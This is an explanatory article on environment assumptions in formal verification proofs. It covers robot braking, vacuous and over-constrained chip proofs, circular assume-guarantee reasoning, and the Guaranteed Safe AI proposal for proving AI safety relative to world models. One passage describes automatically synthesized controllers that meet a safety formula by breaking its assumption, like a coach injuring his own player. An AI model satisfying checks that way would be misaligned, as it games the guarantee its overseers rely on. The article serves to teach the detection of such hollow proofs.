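# Environment assumptions in proofs about the safety of AI systems

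## What a safety proof assumes about its surroundings

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, such as a chip, a computer program or a robot's controller, behaves as its designers intend. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs that somebody tried, a proof covers every run of a mathematical model of the system, even if there are infinitely many. The proof needs environment assumptions, which are conditions on the system's inputs or surroundings that it takes as given. For example, a proof might assume that the brakes grip, that the sensor reaches as far as its data sheet states, or that nobody runs in the building. The proof establishes a guarantee, which is a property that the system has whenever the assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the proof gives no information about what the system will do.

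For decades, engineers who verify chips, communication protocols and software have seen flawed assumptions let proofs pass while faults remained. Some researchers now propose guarantees of the same form for powerful AI systems, relative to a mathematical description of the world, and those guarantees can fail in the same ways.

### The form of the claim

A proof about a machine needs assumptions because what people want from the machine is nearly always a condition on the world outside it. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the lift's computer can only switch a motor and read sensors. As the car rises, a sensor comes on 8.25 inches below the floor, the program cuts the motor, and the car coasts another 8 inches, stopping a quarter of an inch short. The coasting is a property of the machinery.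 If the car coasts 12 inches instead, the program still meets its specification, but passengers find a step of nearly four inches. Jackson writes the relation as E, S ⊢ R, meaning that one can deduce the requirement R from the environment's properties E and the machine's specified behaviour S, with no further knowledge of the environment.

The claim has the general form "in model M, if assumptions A hold, then guarantee G holds", where the conditional is written A → G.

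The system is what the engineers build, and the environment is whatever interacts with it. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) models both as simple machines connected in a loop. The system reads input signals and writes output signals, while the environment reads those outputs and writes the next inputs. A trace is an infinite list of which signals were on at each step of one such exchange. A specification defines which traces are acceptable, and a system meets it if every trace the system can produce is acceptable.

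A trace satisfies a specification of the form A → G if it violates the environment assumptions A or satisfies the guarantee G. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) lays this out as a table of four cases. Only one counts as a failure, the case in which the environment keeps to the assumptions and the system breaks the guarantee. A run in which the environment violates A and the system violates G is therefore as acceptable as a run in which both hold.

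Engineers prove such claims in two main ways. In model checking, software examines every behaviour of a finite model and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a trace that breaks it. In a deductive proof, a person or a program derives the property from axioms about the program and the physics, and software checks each step. Deductive proof can handle quantities with infinitely many possible values, such as speeds and distances. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses it to prove collision-avoidance rules for all values of the speed limits, whereas a test would have to fix one value per run. With either method, the result applies to the model, and verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic" (Mitsch et al., 2016).

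### A robot that stops for people

Suppose a delivery robot drives down a corridor at 2 m/s. When its sensor detects a person 5 m away, the controller takes 0.5 s to react, and the brakes then slow the robot at 2 m/s². The robot covers 1 m during the reaction time. Braking takes another second at an average speed of 1 m/s, which adds another metre. The robot therefore stops 1.5 s after detecting the person, having travelled 2 m.

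The guarantee G is that nobody touches the robot while it is moving. The assumptions A are that people approach at no more than 1.5 m/s and that the sensor detects everyone at 5 m. In the 1.5 s the robot takes to stop, it travels 2 m and a person covers at most 2.25 m. Together they close at most 4.25 m, so at least 0.75 m remains when the robot stops, and the guarantee holds.

If people instead approach at 3 m/s, a jogging pace, they cover 4.5 m, the total comes to 6.5 m, and the proof fails. The counterexample is a jogger who heads straight for the robot and meets it about 1.06 s after detection, while the robot is still moving at almost 0.9 m/s. For an approach speed V, the distance closed is 2 + 1.5V metres, so the proof works below 2 m/s and fails above it.

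Mitsch and colleagues proved the full version of this theorem in the theorem prover KeYmaera, for robots that steer along curves and for obstacles that move in any direction up to a known top speed. For a robot that holds its speed until it brakes, their condition is that the distance must exceed

v²/2b + V·v/b + ε(v + V),

where v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, V the top speed of obstacles and ε the longest reaction delay. The corridor's numbers give 4.25 m and 6.5 m again. Engineers who put robot arms next to people use the same sum. The formula in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm* adds margins for a person's reach and for errors in the measured positions.

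Under this guarantee, which Mitsch and colleagues call passive safety, a person can still walk into the robot once it has stopped. They also prove a stronger guarantee, that the robot leaves other moving things enough room to stop as well. That proof requires knowing how hard those things can brake and how fast they react. A weaker guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and assumes that they never move, so readers need to know the assumptions to judge how much any of these guarantees covers.

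An environment assumption can take some care to find. Mitsch and colleagues state their theorems in the form F → [α]G, which means that every run of the program α from a starting state with property F leads to states with property G. The speed limit on obstacles is inside α, where the model picks an arbitrary velocity for the obstacle and discards the run if that velocity exceeds V. F only requires the robot to start at rest, plus two technical conditions on its steering and direction. Dotzel, Mitsch and Platzer (2023), in *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, find that models of this kind contain such constraints in the stated assumptions, in the conditions on control switches and in the limits on the differential equations. Because the constraints are so scattered, excessive ones are hard to detect systematically.

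### Why assuming more never breaks a proof

Suppose the building does have joggers, so the engineer has to raise the limit on people's speed to 3 m/s and the proof fails. The engineer could repair it honestly in several ways. For instance, at half its speed the robot would stop within 1 s and 0.75 m. A jogger would cover 3 m in that time, so the gap would close by 3.75 m, which is less than the 5 m allowed. But the engineer could also leave the robot unchanged and add the assumption that nobody comes within 5 m of a moving robot.

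The theorem can now be proved for any brakes. By assumption, everyone is more than 5 m away whenever the robot is moving, so nobody is touching it. The proof doesn't use the robot's speed, reaction time or braking power. It would still hold if the robot braked at only 0.01 m/s² and needed more than 200 m to stop. In the model, the sensor never has anyone to detect while the robot moves, so the braking rule is never applied, even though the real corridor still has joggers in it.

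A claim of the form A → G holds if every trace of M that satisfies the assumptions A also satisfies the guarantee G. Adding an assumption can only remove traces from the set that needs checking. A proof that passed before therefore still passes, and one that failed may start to pass, because the removed traces may include all the counterexamples. If the assumptions exclude every trace, any guarantee follows, including one the robot cannot meet.

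An engineer whose proof fails can always make progress by assuming more. This is usually legitimate, because verification tools try inputs that the real surroundings would never supply. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) describes the spurious failures that result when a system's true assumptions are left implicit, as they often are, since few projects document them fully. Adding the missing assumption is then the correct repair. Bloem and colleagues remark that engineers typically add assumptions as they need them. But the tool gives the same verdict whether an assumption is well founded or merely convenient. YosysHQ's *Interpreting results FAQS*, part of the documentation for a hardware verification tool, confirms that an assumption can hide every counterexample to a property even when the two share no logic.

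An easily missed assumption can determine whether a program passes verification. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (Brugger, Keusch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, with the guarantee that the result equals n(n + 1)/2. The stated condition on the input is that n is at most 1000. Just before the loop, however, a line has the verifier assume that the counter, which is 0 at that point, does not exceed n. This excludes all negative inputs from the proof, so the verifier accepts the program even though it fails for n = −3, which the stated condition permits. The program returns 0, while the formula gives 3. Brugger and colleagues call assumptions "a common cause of unsound verification results" and add that a successful run of a verification tool gives little indication of what has been achieved.

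A deadline encourages people to assume more or guarantee less so that a proof passes, but theorists who study how to combine components rank such claims lower. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) uses a definition in which one contract is at least as good as another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. By that definition, the 5 m rule made the robot's contract worse, even though the proof then passed.

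### Four kinds of bad assumption

A safety proof's assumptions about a system's environment can be contradictory, too narrow, false when the system is used, or open to sabotage by the system itself. Different evidence exposes each fault, so it is important to distinguish them.

If a proof's assumptions contradict each other, no run satisfies them all, so the proof passes without checking anything. In the corridor, one file might contain the assumption that everybody moves at no more than 1.5 m/s, and another, left over from a different project, the assumption that a courier on a scooter is always present and moving at 2 m/s or more. Each is harmless alone, but together they rule out every run. *Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System* (2015), on software for small drones, reports that contradictory assumptions are easy to add in the model checker CBMC. They eliminate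 all executions after the line where they occur, and a set of annotations can have this effect even if each one is correct by itself.

Careful reading does not reliably catch contradictory assumptions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) gives an example from a project that uses AI agents to translate mathematics into machine-checkable form. The example is a formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions that occur in optics. A check that translated the formal statement back into ordinary language rated it faithful to the original. A later review of the proof found that two of its hypotheses, one about the completeness of the list of zeros and one about their order, contradicted each other. Software can at least look for contradictions without information about the site where the system will run, because a contradiction is a purely logical fault.

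An assumption can also be consistent but too narrow, a fault that engineers call over-constraint. The 5 m rule has this fault because it excludes the situations in which the robot needs its brakes, even though an empty corridor satisfies it. Chatterjee and colleagues describe an example from hardware design. They wanted a controller that eventually grants every request but gives no grant in the step after a "cancel" signal. No controller can guarantee this, because the environment could send "cancel" forever. Assuming that it never sends "cancel" makes the specification achievable, but a controller built on that assumption would ignore the signal. It is also enough to make the weaker assumption that the "cancel" signal eventually turns off after every request.

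A proof's assumptions about its surroundings may be narrow on purpose, and it then matters whether the people who rely on the proof know this. The ISO (2010) standard on how far from a dangerous machine to place light curtains and similar safeguards bases its distances on the speeds of walking and arm movements. It states that it does not cover running, jumping or falling, so readers can find out that the calculation leaves out somebody who trips and falls towards the machine.

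Other assumptions are reasonable when the engineers write them down but false where the system runs. The assumption that people move no faster than 1.5 m/s may hold in an office but not in a school. A wet floor that halves the robot's braking power increases its stopping time to 2.5 s and its stopping distance to 3 m. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3.75 m in that time, and the total of 6.75 m exceeds the sensor's range, even though everyone in the corridor has behaved as assumed. Jackson points out that installing a machine also changes its surroundings, so the assumptions have to describe the world with the machine in it, and traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. For example, people who have learned that the robot always stops may begin to cut in front of it.

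Over-constrained assumptions overlap with assumptions that are false in use, because a narrow assumption becomes false the first time an excluded situation occurs. In practice, a designer can often recognise an over-constraint by comparing the specification with what everyone already knows about the site, while finding an assumption that is false in use requires measurements on site, for example of the floor.

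Finally, the system may be able to break an assumption by its own actions. The robot can break the 5 m rule by driving up to a person who is standing still, because distance depends on both parties. From then on, A → G is true of that run whatever the robot does. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured, then keeps the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes. A human designer would seldom build such a controller on purpose. The danger is greater when software searches for a controller that satisfies the formula, because breaking the assumption is one way to satisfy it.

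### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to bring claims of the form A → G to AI. The position paper has seventeen authors, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and its lead author David Dalrymple worked at ARIA, a British government research agency. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical AI system, since testers may miss a failure that is present, and they name three components that together could:

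- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate, open to inspection, that the AI system meets the safety specification relative to the world model.

Their "safety specification" corresponds to the guarantee G alone, whereas a specification in the sense used above joins A and G.

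Under the paper's Definition 3.1, an AI system is "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a safety specification, a verifier and a world model that each meet a criterion. The safety specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative assurance, such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm, that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model must cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should over-approximate them conservatively where feasible.

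An over-approximate model allows for more than can really happen, so that it includes everything that does happen. Mitsch and colleagues use one in which an obstacle can instantly change to any direction and any permitted speed, which no pedestrian could do. A proof that holds for such obstacles also holds for real ones, provided that the real ones stay below the top speed.

The world model plays the role of A. The correspondence is almost exact in one of the paper's examples, where the task is to translate programs from one programming language to another. The world model there consists of constraints on the program's inputs, labelled pre-conditions, and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. For the corridor robot, the world model would contain the 1.5 m/s limit, the range of the sensor and the physics of the brakes. It therefore includes part of what the robot proof counted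 as the model M, and everything in it can be wrong in the same ways as an assumption.

In the formal version of the definition, given in an appendix, the world model is a function that takes the present state of the world and an action of the AI system and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The larger the set, the weaker the assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using such sets to model people, whose behaviour is too complex to predict in detail. The model lists a range of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them.

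The argument about strengthening also applies here. If the safety specification scores an AI system by its worst result over the set, deleting possibilities from the set can raise the score but never lower it. Read literally, the appendix even allows an empty set, over which the worst case is perfect by default. The criterion about relevant effects rules out such a model. The verifier cannot enforce that criterion, because its result is relative to whatever world model it receives, so somebody has to compare the model with the world.

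Dalrymple and colleagues write that world models make their designers' assumptions explicit, that those assumptions "may hold only part of the time", and that people should therefore be able to audit the model or monitor it while the system runs. They also rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At the lowest level there is no world model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. The next levels are, in ascending order, black-box simulators, causal models that human experts have fully audited, and models proven to be sound abstractions of physical law. The highest level also has no world model, because the safety specification holds in all possible worlds and A therefore excludes nothing. Hardly any useful property of a robot in a corridor could reach that level, since the robot's brakes fail in some possible worlds.

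For the levels in between, the paper gives a simple bound that accounts for error in the model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably satisfies its specification over n steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error of one in a thousand per step and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent, even if the proof is correct. Reducing ε is the difficult part, and other researchers dispute whether it is possible for the systems that matter most. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a line of research and notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

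## Assumptions that leave too little to check

When assumptions exclude every run in which the system fails, as the 5 m rule did in the corridor, a verification tool gives the same report as it would for a design without faults. Much of the published experience with this problem comes from chip design, where engineers call an assumption about a circuit's inputs a "constraint".

### Requests that never arrive

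For example, a circuit with one input, "request", and one output, "acknowledge", might be required to acknowledge every request at the next step. A run breaks this property if it contains a request that is not acknowledged at the next step.

Suppose a designer has wired the output wrongly, so that the circuit never acknowledges a request. Over four steps, the request signal can follow 16 patterns, because it is either on or off at each step. The circuit fails on the 14 patterns with a request in at least one of the first three steps. (A request at the fourth step would need an acknowledgement at the fifth.) If we assume that no request ever occurs, the only pattern left is the one with the signal always off, and the circuit doesn't fail on it. The same is true of longer runs, so the model checker reports a proof for the faulty circuit.

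In a property such as "if there is a request, then an acknowledgement follows", logicians call the "if" part the antecedent. An antecedent failure occurs when that part can never be true. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), who trace the term to a 1994 paper by Beatty and Bryant, discuss a version of this property in which the acknowledgement may come at any later time. They point out that if no request can occur, the environment alone makes the property true, so it holds for any system in that environment. Antecedent failure is the simplest case of a vacuous proof, in which some part of the property has no effect on the result.

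Siemens' *Formal Tech Tip* (2017), a guide for users of the company's verification software, describes three ways in which an antecedent can become impossible. First, the property itself may require a signal to be on and off at once. Engineers can miss this because signals pass through layers of logic and change names between parts of a design. Second, constraints on the inputs may rule out the antecedent. Third, the design may never do what the property describes. In Siemens' example, an engineer writes properties for a traffic light that turns from red straight to green, but a colleague has sent the design of a European model that flashes yellow in between. The tool then reports the properties as vacuous, although no assumption caused the problem.

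### Assumptions that conflict only in combination

Requests can become impossible even if no single assumption forbids them. Suppose the circuit receives its requests over a bus, a shared set of wires, and the verification files contain three assumptions about it:

- The bus carries requests only while its "ready" signal is on.
- The "ready" signal is off in low-power mode.
- The bus stays in low-power mode.

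Three assumptions about a bus can together exclude every request, even though any two of them allow requests: the bus stays in low-power mode, "ready" is off in low-power mode, and requests arrive only when "ready" is on. Without the first, the bus can leave low-power mode, "ready" can come on, and requests can follow. Without the second, requests can arrive in low-power mode, and without the third, they can arrive at any time. The first assumption might be left over from an early run that somebody wanted to keep simple, while the other two describe the bus correctly.

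These three assumptions still permit many runs, unlike the contradictory ones about the courier in the corridor. The tool can therefore properly test properties about low-power mode, and some of those may fail. An engineer who sees these failures has some reason to think the set-up works, and may not suspect that every property about requests has passed vacuously.

Such conflicts are hard to find by reading the constraints because there are so many possible combinations. In *The Importance of Complete Signoff Methodology for Formal Verification*, Parmar, Singleton and Jacob re-examined the verification of a branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which way a program will go next. The verification had 40 constraints, which form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples.

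### Legal inputs that drop out

Over-constraint can also hide a fault when requests do occur and the circuit responds to them. Suppose a circuit receives packets whose length ranges from 0 to 255 bytes, which takes eight bits to store. The designer has mistakenly given the circuit only seven bits for the length, so it records a 200-byte packet as 72 bytes. The property to be proved is that the recorded length always equals the true length. If a constraint holds the highest bit of the length at 0, the proof covers only lengths from 0 to 127, which the circuit records correctly, so the proof passes despite the fault.

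This proof isn't vacuous in the way the proof about requests was, because packets arrive, the circuit records them, and the tool compares the two numbers. But the constraint excludes half of the legal lengths, including every one that the circuit gets wrong. An engineer who asked for an example run might see a packet of 60 bytes and find nothing odd about it. Parmar and colleagues give a similar example, in which a constraint ties the highest bit of an input to 0 and a property passes despite a bug in the design.

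Engineers find missing constraints more easily than excessive ones. When a constraint is missing, the verification tool tries inputs that cannot occur in reality and reports failures, which someone investigates and traces to the missing constraint. When constraints are too tight, properties pass, so nobody has a failure to investigate.

The usual routine makes this worse. Keng, Qin and colleagues observe in *Debugging Missing Assumptions in a Formal Verification Environment* that when a tool returns a counterexample, the user typically does not know whether the cause is a bug in the design, a badly written property or a missing assumption. An engineer who wrongly blames the design will look for a bug, fail to find one and think again, but one who wrongly blames a missing assumption will add it, see the property pass and move on to the next failure. The second kind of mistake can therefore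 accumulate over a project. Keng and colleagues present an algorithm that generates candidate assumptions from a counterexample, which saves work when an assumption really is missing, but somebody still has to decide whether the real environment rules out the failing run.

### What engineers have reported

The best-known figures come from IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, where Beer and colleagues reported in 1997 that typically 20 per cent of specifications pass vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design (quoted by Gurfinkel and Chechik). They added that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design or in what the engineers had written about it and its environment. Their tool also produced an example run for each formula that passed non-vacuously, and by examining these runs they found problems with about 10 per cent of the formulas.

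Among 100 passing formulas, those rates would mean 20 vacuous passes and another 8 with a fault that only the example run revealed, so more than a quarter of the passes would be misleading. But the figures summarize one laboratory's experience, and Beer and colleagues published no dataset, so nobody can check how they counted or how much the rates varied between projects. The figures also describe first runs, when specifications are still drafts, so they are little help in estimating how many vacuous proofs remain when a team declares a design finished.

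Later work narrows the claim that vacuity always indicates a problem. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) note that researchers have used several definitions of vacuity since then, and that in published studies engineers do not regard every vacuity a tool detects as a problem. They define a stricter category, temporal antecedent failure, which extends antecedent failure to properties about sequences of events. In their experience, this kind always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. This is again practitioners' testimony, though Shoham Ben-David was also on the IBM team and had years to reconsider the original claim. The problem has persisted since the 1990s. In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) list vacuous passes among the practical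 obstacles for properties that language models write.

Vacuity is one of several ways to obtain a false proof. In "Formal verification's greatest bloopers", a chapter of their textbook *Formal Verification*, Seligman, Schubert and Kumar describe real cases in which a "formally proven" design turned out to contain errors. They attribute the simplest cases to misuse of SystemVerilog, a language in which engineers describe circuits and their properties. For example, an engineer who types "assume" instead of "assert" tells the tool to take for granted the property it should prove. They recommend automatic code checks and manual review to guard against such mistakes.

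The chapter also describes vacuity problems, where the proof ignores part of the problem space. The recommended precautions include reviewing the reset conditions and using cover properties, which test whether the tool can reach a named situation. A circuit does nothing of interest while its reset signal is on, so if the set-up never releases the signal, almost every property goes untested. For implicit or misunderstood assumptions, which no tool setting can fix, the chapter prescribes careful review.

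Assumptions can also enter a proof because the tool is too slow. Safarpour (2018), in *Formal fundamentals*, recounts a meeting with a customer of his employer, Synopsys, which sells verification software. The customer's tool had left many properties inconclusive, or had checked them only for runs up to a limited length. "I added some constraints, got all proofs and moved on", the customer told him. The customer added the constraints to get more full proofs, not to hide a failure. Extra constraints make a full proof easier because they leave the tool less to search.

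Safarpour illustrates the loss of coverage with a square of 100 by 100 cells, where the tool should check all 10,000 for bugs. A constraint that keeps both coordinates below 10 leaves only 100 cells, so the tool finishes quickly but examines just 1 per cent of the square. The anecdote is good evidence that competent users make this mistake, but Safarpour does not say whether the customer's design had bugs in the part the tool skipped, so it doesn't show how much harm results.

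Well-documented cases of harm are harder to find than warnings. Parmar and colleagues first write that their analysis of the branch predictor exposed several over-constraints, and that removing them revealed bugs. But their results section reports that a check of 1,110 points in the design found no over-constraint, and that all four newly discovered bugs came from extending the search beyond the original limit of 15 steps. The paper therefore shows how a team can stop a search too early, but it cannot count as a case of bugs hidden by over-constraint. Parmar and colleagues, like Safarpour, also work for Synopsys, which has a commercial interest in the subject. It follows from logic that over-constraint can hide bugs, but how often it lets serious ones through remains uncertain.

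### How much the cancel signal has to give way

Some assumptions are unavoidable, so engineers need to know how to assume enough without assuming too much. The controller with a "cancel" signal that Chatterjee and colleagues describe shows how delicate this can be. The controller reads two inputs, "request" and "cancel", and has one output, "grant". Its specification has two rules:

- G(request → X F grant): the controller grants every request at some later step.
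- G((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant): after any step with a "cancel" or a grant, the next step has no grant.

G means "at every step", X "at the next step", F "now or at some later step", ∨ "or" and ¬ "not". The two rules conflict if the environment sends requests and never releases "cancel", so the controller needs an assumption that rules out this behavior.

The crudest assumption is G(¬cancel), which means that "cancel" never occurs. A controller could then turn "grant" on at every second step without reading its inputs. Every request would get a grant, and no two grants would come in a row. The rule against a grant after a "cancel" would hold trivially because its condition never arises, which is called antecedent failure.

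A weaker assumption is G F(¬cancel), which lets the environment turn "cancel" on any number of times, provided that it always turns it off again eventually. The controller can then keep "grant" off until it sees a step without "cancel", and grant at the next step. Chatterjee and colleagues still object to this assumption, because it requires the environment to turn "cancel" off even when nobody has requested anything.

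It seems natural to tie the obligation to requests with G(request → F ¬cancel), so that "cancel" has to be off at the time of each request or later. But this is too weak by a single step. The controller sets its output at each step before it reads the inputs, and the environment can exploit that as follows:

1. At step 0 "grant" is off. The environment sends a request with "cancel" off, which already satisfies the assumption for this request.
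2. If the controller does not grant at step 1, the environment turns "cancel" on at that step and leaves it on. Every later grant would break the rules, so the request goes unanswered.
3. If the controller does grant at step 1, the environment sends another request at that step, again with "cancel" off, and turns "cancel" on for good from step 2. The controller cannot grant at step 2, because it has just granted, or at any later step, because of "cancel". The new request goes unanswered.

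Adding one symbol repairs the assumption. G(request → X F ¬cancel) requires "cancel" to be off at some step strictly after each request, which makes it possible for a controller to follow both rules. This assumption is still stronger than necessary, because "cancel" only has to turn off if the request is still waiting for a grant. Chatterjee and colleagues show that infinitely many sufficient assumptions lie between the version that is one step too weak and the repaired one. They conclude that "weakest" and "desirable" are both hard to define for assumptions.

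They nevertheless give an algorithm that proposes an assumption. It treats the specification as a game between the system and its environment, in which the system tries to satisfy the specification. If the system cannot win, the algorithm removes as few of the environment's moves as possible. It then adds fairness conditions, which require that if the environment has infinitely many chances to make a certain move, it makes that move infinitely often. Finding the smallest set of fairness conditions is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases, so the algorithm instead finds a set in which every condition is needed.

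An engineer who only wants the tool to succeed has no reason to prefer the subtle formulas to G(¬cancel), which is the shortest and also works. The subtle formulas are better when the controller is in use and somebody sends "cancel" expecting it to obey. The algorithm works from the specification alone, so somebody has to check the device itself to find out whether it really releases "cancel" after a request.

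### Over-constraint as a way to find bugs

Verification engineers sometimes over-constrain a design on purpose, which is a sound way to find bugs. Any failing run that the tool finds under the extra assumptions is also a failing run without them, and the bug is real if the actual environment can produce that run. If the search finds no failure, the engineers learn only about the runs it covered.

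In *Formal Verification Experiences*, Yeung, Eslinger and Hou use this method to track down bugs that have already appeared in manufactured chips. In one case, a sequence of write commands made a computer memory fail, and the team suspected the circuit that controls it. That circuit has five interfaces through which other parts of the chip send it commands. The team first disabled four of them to focus the tool on traffic through one, and later enabled others to study how the interfaces interact. *Never too late with formal*, a set of slides on the same kind of work, likewise suggests restricting the interfaces that play no part in the failure but leaving the relevant inputs free, because the tool may then also find related bugs.

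Another of Yeung and colleagues' cases shows the value of starting without constraints. A memory controller sometimes returned old data because it carried out a read before an earlier write had finished. The chip ran for two to eight hours before each failure, and simulation never reproduced the fault. The team began with all interfaces unconstrained. After they refined the properties, the tool reached the bug with a few well-timed transactions, but through a different sequence of events than in the laboratory. Further work showed that the same weakness could cause several failures, including the one observed. If the team had begun with constraints that matched the laboratory failure exactly, the tool could not have found the others.

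An engineer can also use deliberate over-constraint in a proof by dividing the problem into cases and proving every one. Safarpour calls this case-splitting and regards it as the disciplined form of what his customer did. In his square, it would mean checking all 100 blocks of 10 by 10 cells instead of only the first. The engineer also has to show that the cases together include every legal run.

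Yeung and colleagues suggest separate proof runs for a design's different modes of operation, with a constraint that fixes the mode in each. Suppose a design has two modes and can switch between them at any time. Two proofs, each with the mode fixed from start to finish, omit every sequence in which the design switches, so they would miss a fault in the switching logic even though they appear to cover everything. Over ten steps there are 1,024 possible sequences of modes, and the two proofs cover 2 of them.

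Constraints added to find a bug become dangerous when an engineer keeps them in place for a proof. Yeung and colleagues recommend using the same set-up to check the repair, and report that design teams' first repairs have several times failed to solve the problem completely. If a circuit has five interfaces and four are still disabled, a proof would show only that the repair works for traffic through the fifth. The team has to enable the other four and run the proof again before relying on it.

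## Assumptions that components make about each other

A memory controller gets its commands from other parts of the same chip. Engineers can examine those parts, so they can try to prove an assumption about the commands instead of taking it on trust. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they verify each component separately, and each proof assumes what other components must guarantee. This replaces many unsupported assumptions with proved ones, but it can fail badly when two proofs depend on each other.

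### Why engineers prove large systems in pieces

A model checker has to consider every combination of the states of a system's components. Ten components with 100 states each can have 10²⁰ combinations. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) calls this "state explosion" and describes it as the main obstacle to model checking in practice.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared a single shield for a whole line of self-driving cars with separate shields for each car. A shield is a filter that blocks an AI agent's unsafe actions while it learns and afterwards. For three cars, they stopped computing the single shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. After they cut the permitted distance between cars to a quarter of its original value,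 the single shield took 78 minutes to compute, while the separate shields took 3 seconds.

The simplest way to combine separate proofs is a chain. If component M₁ guarantees h whenever f holds, and component M₂ guarantees g whenever h holds, then the two running together guarantee g whenever f holds. lowRISC's *open source correctness proof for ibex* describes such a chain for a small processor called Ibex. The proof has about 900 properties and runs in under 45 minutes, and each step assumes only properties from earlier steps.

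Components often depend on each other in both directions. In the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for networks of safety-critical computers, the computers need synchronized clocks to agree on which of them belong to the group, and they need to know the group's members to synchronize the clocks. Proving each property under the assumption of the other doesn't by itself show that both hold. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, gives a counterexample. Two variables x and y start at 0. One program waits until y is 1 and then sets x to 1, and the other waits until x is 1 and then sets y to 1. The first program guarantees that x eventually becomes 1 if y does, and the second guarantees the reverse. Both proofs are correct, but when the programs run together, each waits for the other forever, and x and y stay at 0.

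Some proofs that look circular are nevertheless sound, because each guarantee depends only on guarantees at earlier times. As Rushby points out, clock synchronization in one round depends on group membership in the previous round, which depends on synchronization in the round before that. Suppose each component keeps its guarantee at every step if all the others kept theirs at all earlier steps. If any guarantee ever failed, there would be a first step at which one did. All guarantees held before that step, so the failing component would have kept its own, which is a contradiction. This argument requires that a failure happens at a definite step, and that a component's proof relies only on what the others did before that step.

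### The Skynet counterexample

In ZipCPU's *Aggregating verified modules together* (2018), the engineer Dan Gisselquist recommended a method for verifying a circuit module that contains a smaller module. A verification tool first proves, for the submodule alone, that its assertions hold if its assumptions about its inputs hold. When verifying the parent, the tool must prove those assumptions, because the parent supplies the inputs, but it may assume the submodule's assertions, because the first proof showed that they follow from the assumptions. Gisselquist had learned the method from a conference presentation by OneSpin Solutions, a verification company.

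The method is wrong, as Gisselquist explained later that year on ZipCPU. Clifford Wolf, who wrote the open-source hardware tool Yosys, had sent him a counterexample named after Skynet, the defence computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. It works as follows:

1. The submodule, "skynet", reads a 32-bit number and has one output, "kill all humans". The output is on exactly when the input is a certain value, DEADBEEF in hexadecimal notation.
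2. The engineer verifies skynet alone, assuming that the input never equals DEADBEEF and asserting that the output is never on. The proof passes, and it is correct.
3. The parent module, "cyberdyne_systems", contains skynet and no other logic. It passes its own input straight through, so DEADBEEF can reach skynet.
4. To verify the parent, the engineer swaps the statements. The tool must prove that the input never equals DEADBEEF, and it may assume that "kill all humans" is never on.
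5. The only possible counterexample is a run in which the input is DEADBEEF. In that run skynet turns its output on, which violates the new assumption, so the tool discards the run and reports a proof.

If LA is the condition on the input and LB the condition on the output, the first proof shows that LA implies LB, and the second shows that LB implies LA. Both implications also hold when LA and LB are both false, as they are in the run where everyone dies. The engineer needed a proof of LA that did not rely on LB. The argument about the first failure does not rule out this run, because the two conditions fail at the same step.

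Gisselquist had used the swap in many of his own designs. He had not counted how often it produced a false proof, but he wrote that the rate might be "as high as thirty percent or more, depending upon the design". The proof he was working on that morning had also passed until he corrected the method. This is one engineer's impression of his own work, so we cannot infer from it how common the problem is elsewhere, but it shows that the flaw affects real designs as well as contrived ones.

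His preferred repair is to stop assuming the submodule's assertions. When he verifies the parent, the tool has to prove both the submodule's assumptions and its assertions. The proof for cyberdyne_systems then fails, as it should. However, the tool repeats work it has already done, so proofs get harder as modules are combined. The swap was meant to avoid this. Another repair he describes is to delete the submodule's internal logic and keep only its properties. The output is then no longer connected to the input, so assuming that the output stays off does not exclude DEADBEEF.

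Deleting logic does not prevent all circular reasoning within a single step. *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice* (Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, 2015) describes a module that drives a signal f and a second module that copies f to a signal g in the same step. The first module's proof assumes that g is always on and that g is never on while f is off. Together, these imply that f is always on, whatever the first module does. The second module's proof assumes that f is on and correctly concludes that g is on. If f starts on, all the proofs pass, even if the first module later turns it off. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at chip companies and a verification consultancy, report that verification tools warn about circular wiring but not about this kind of circular reasoning.

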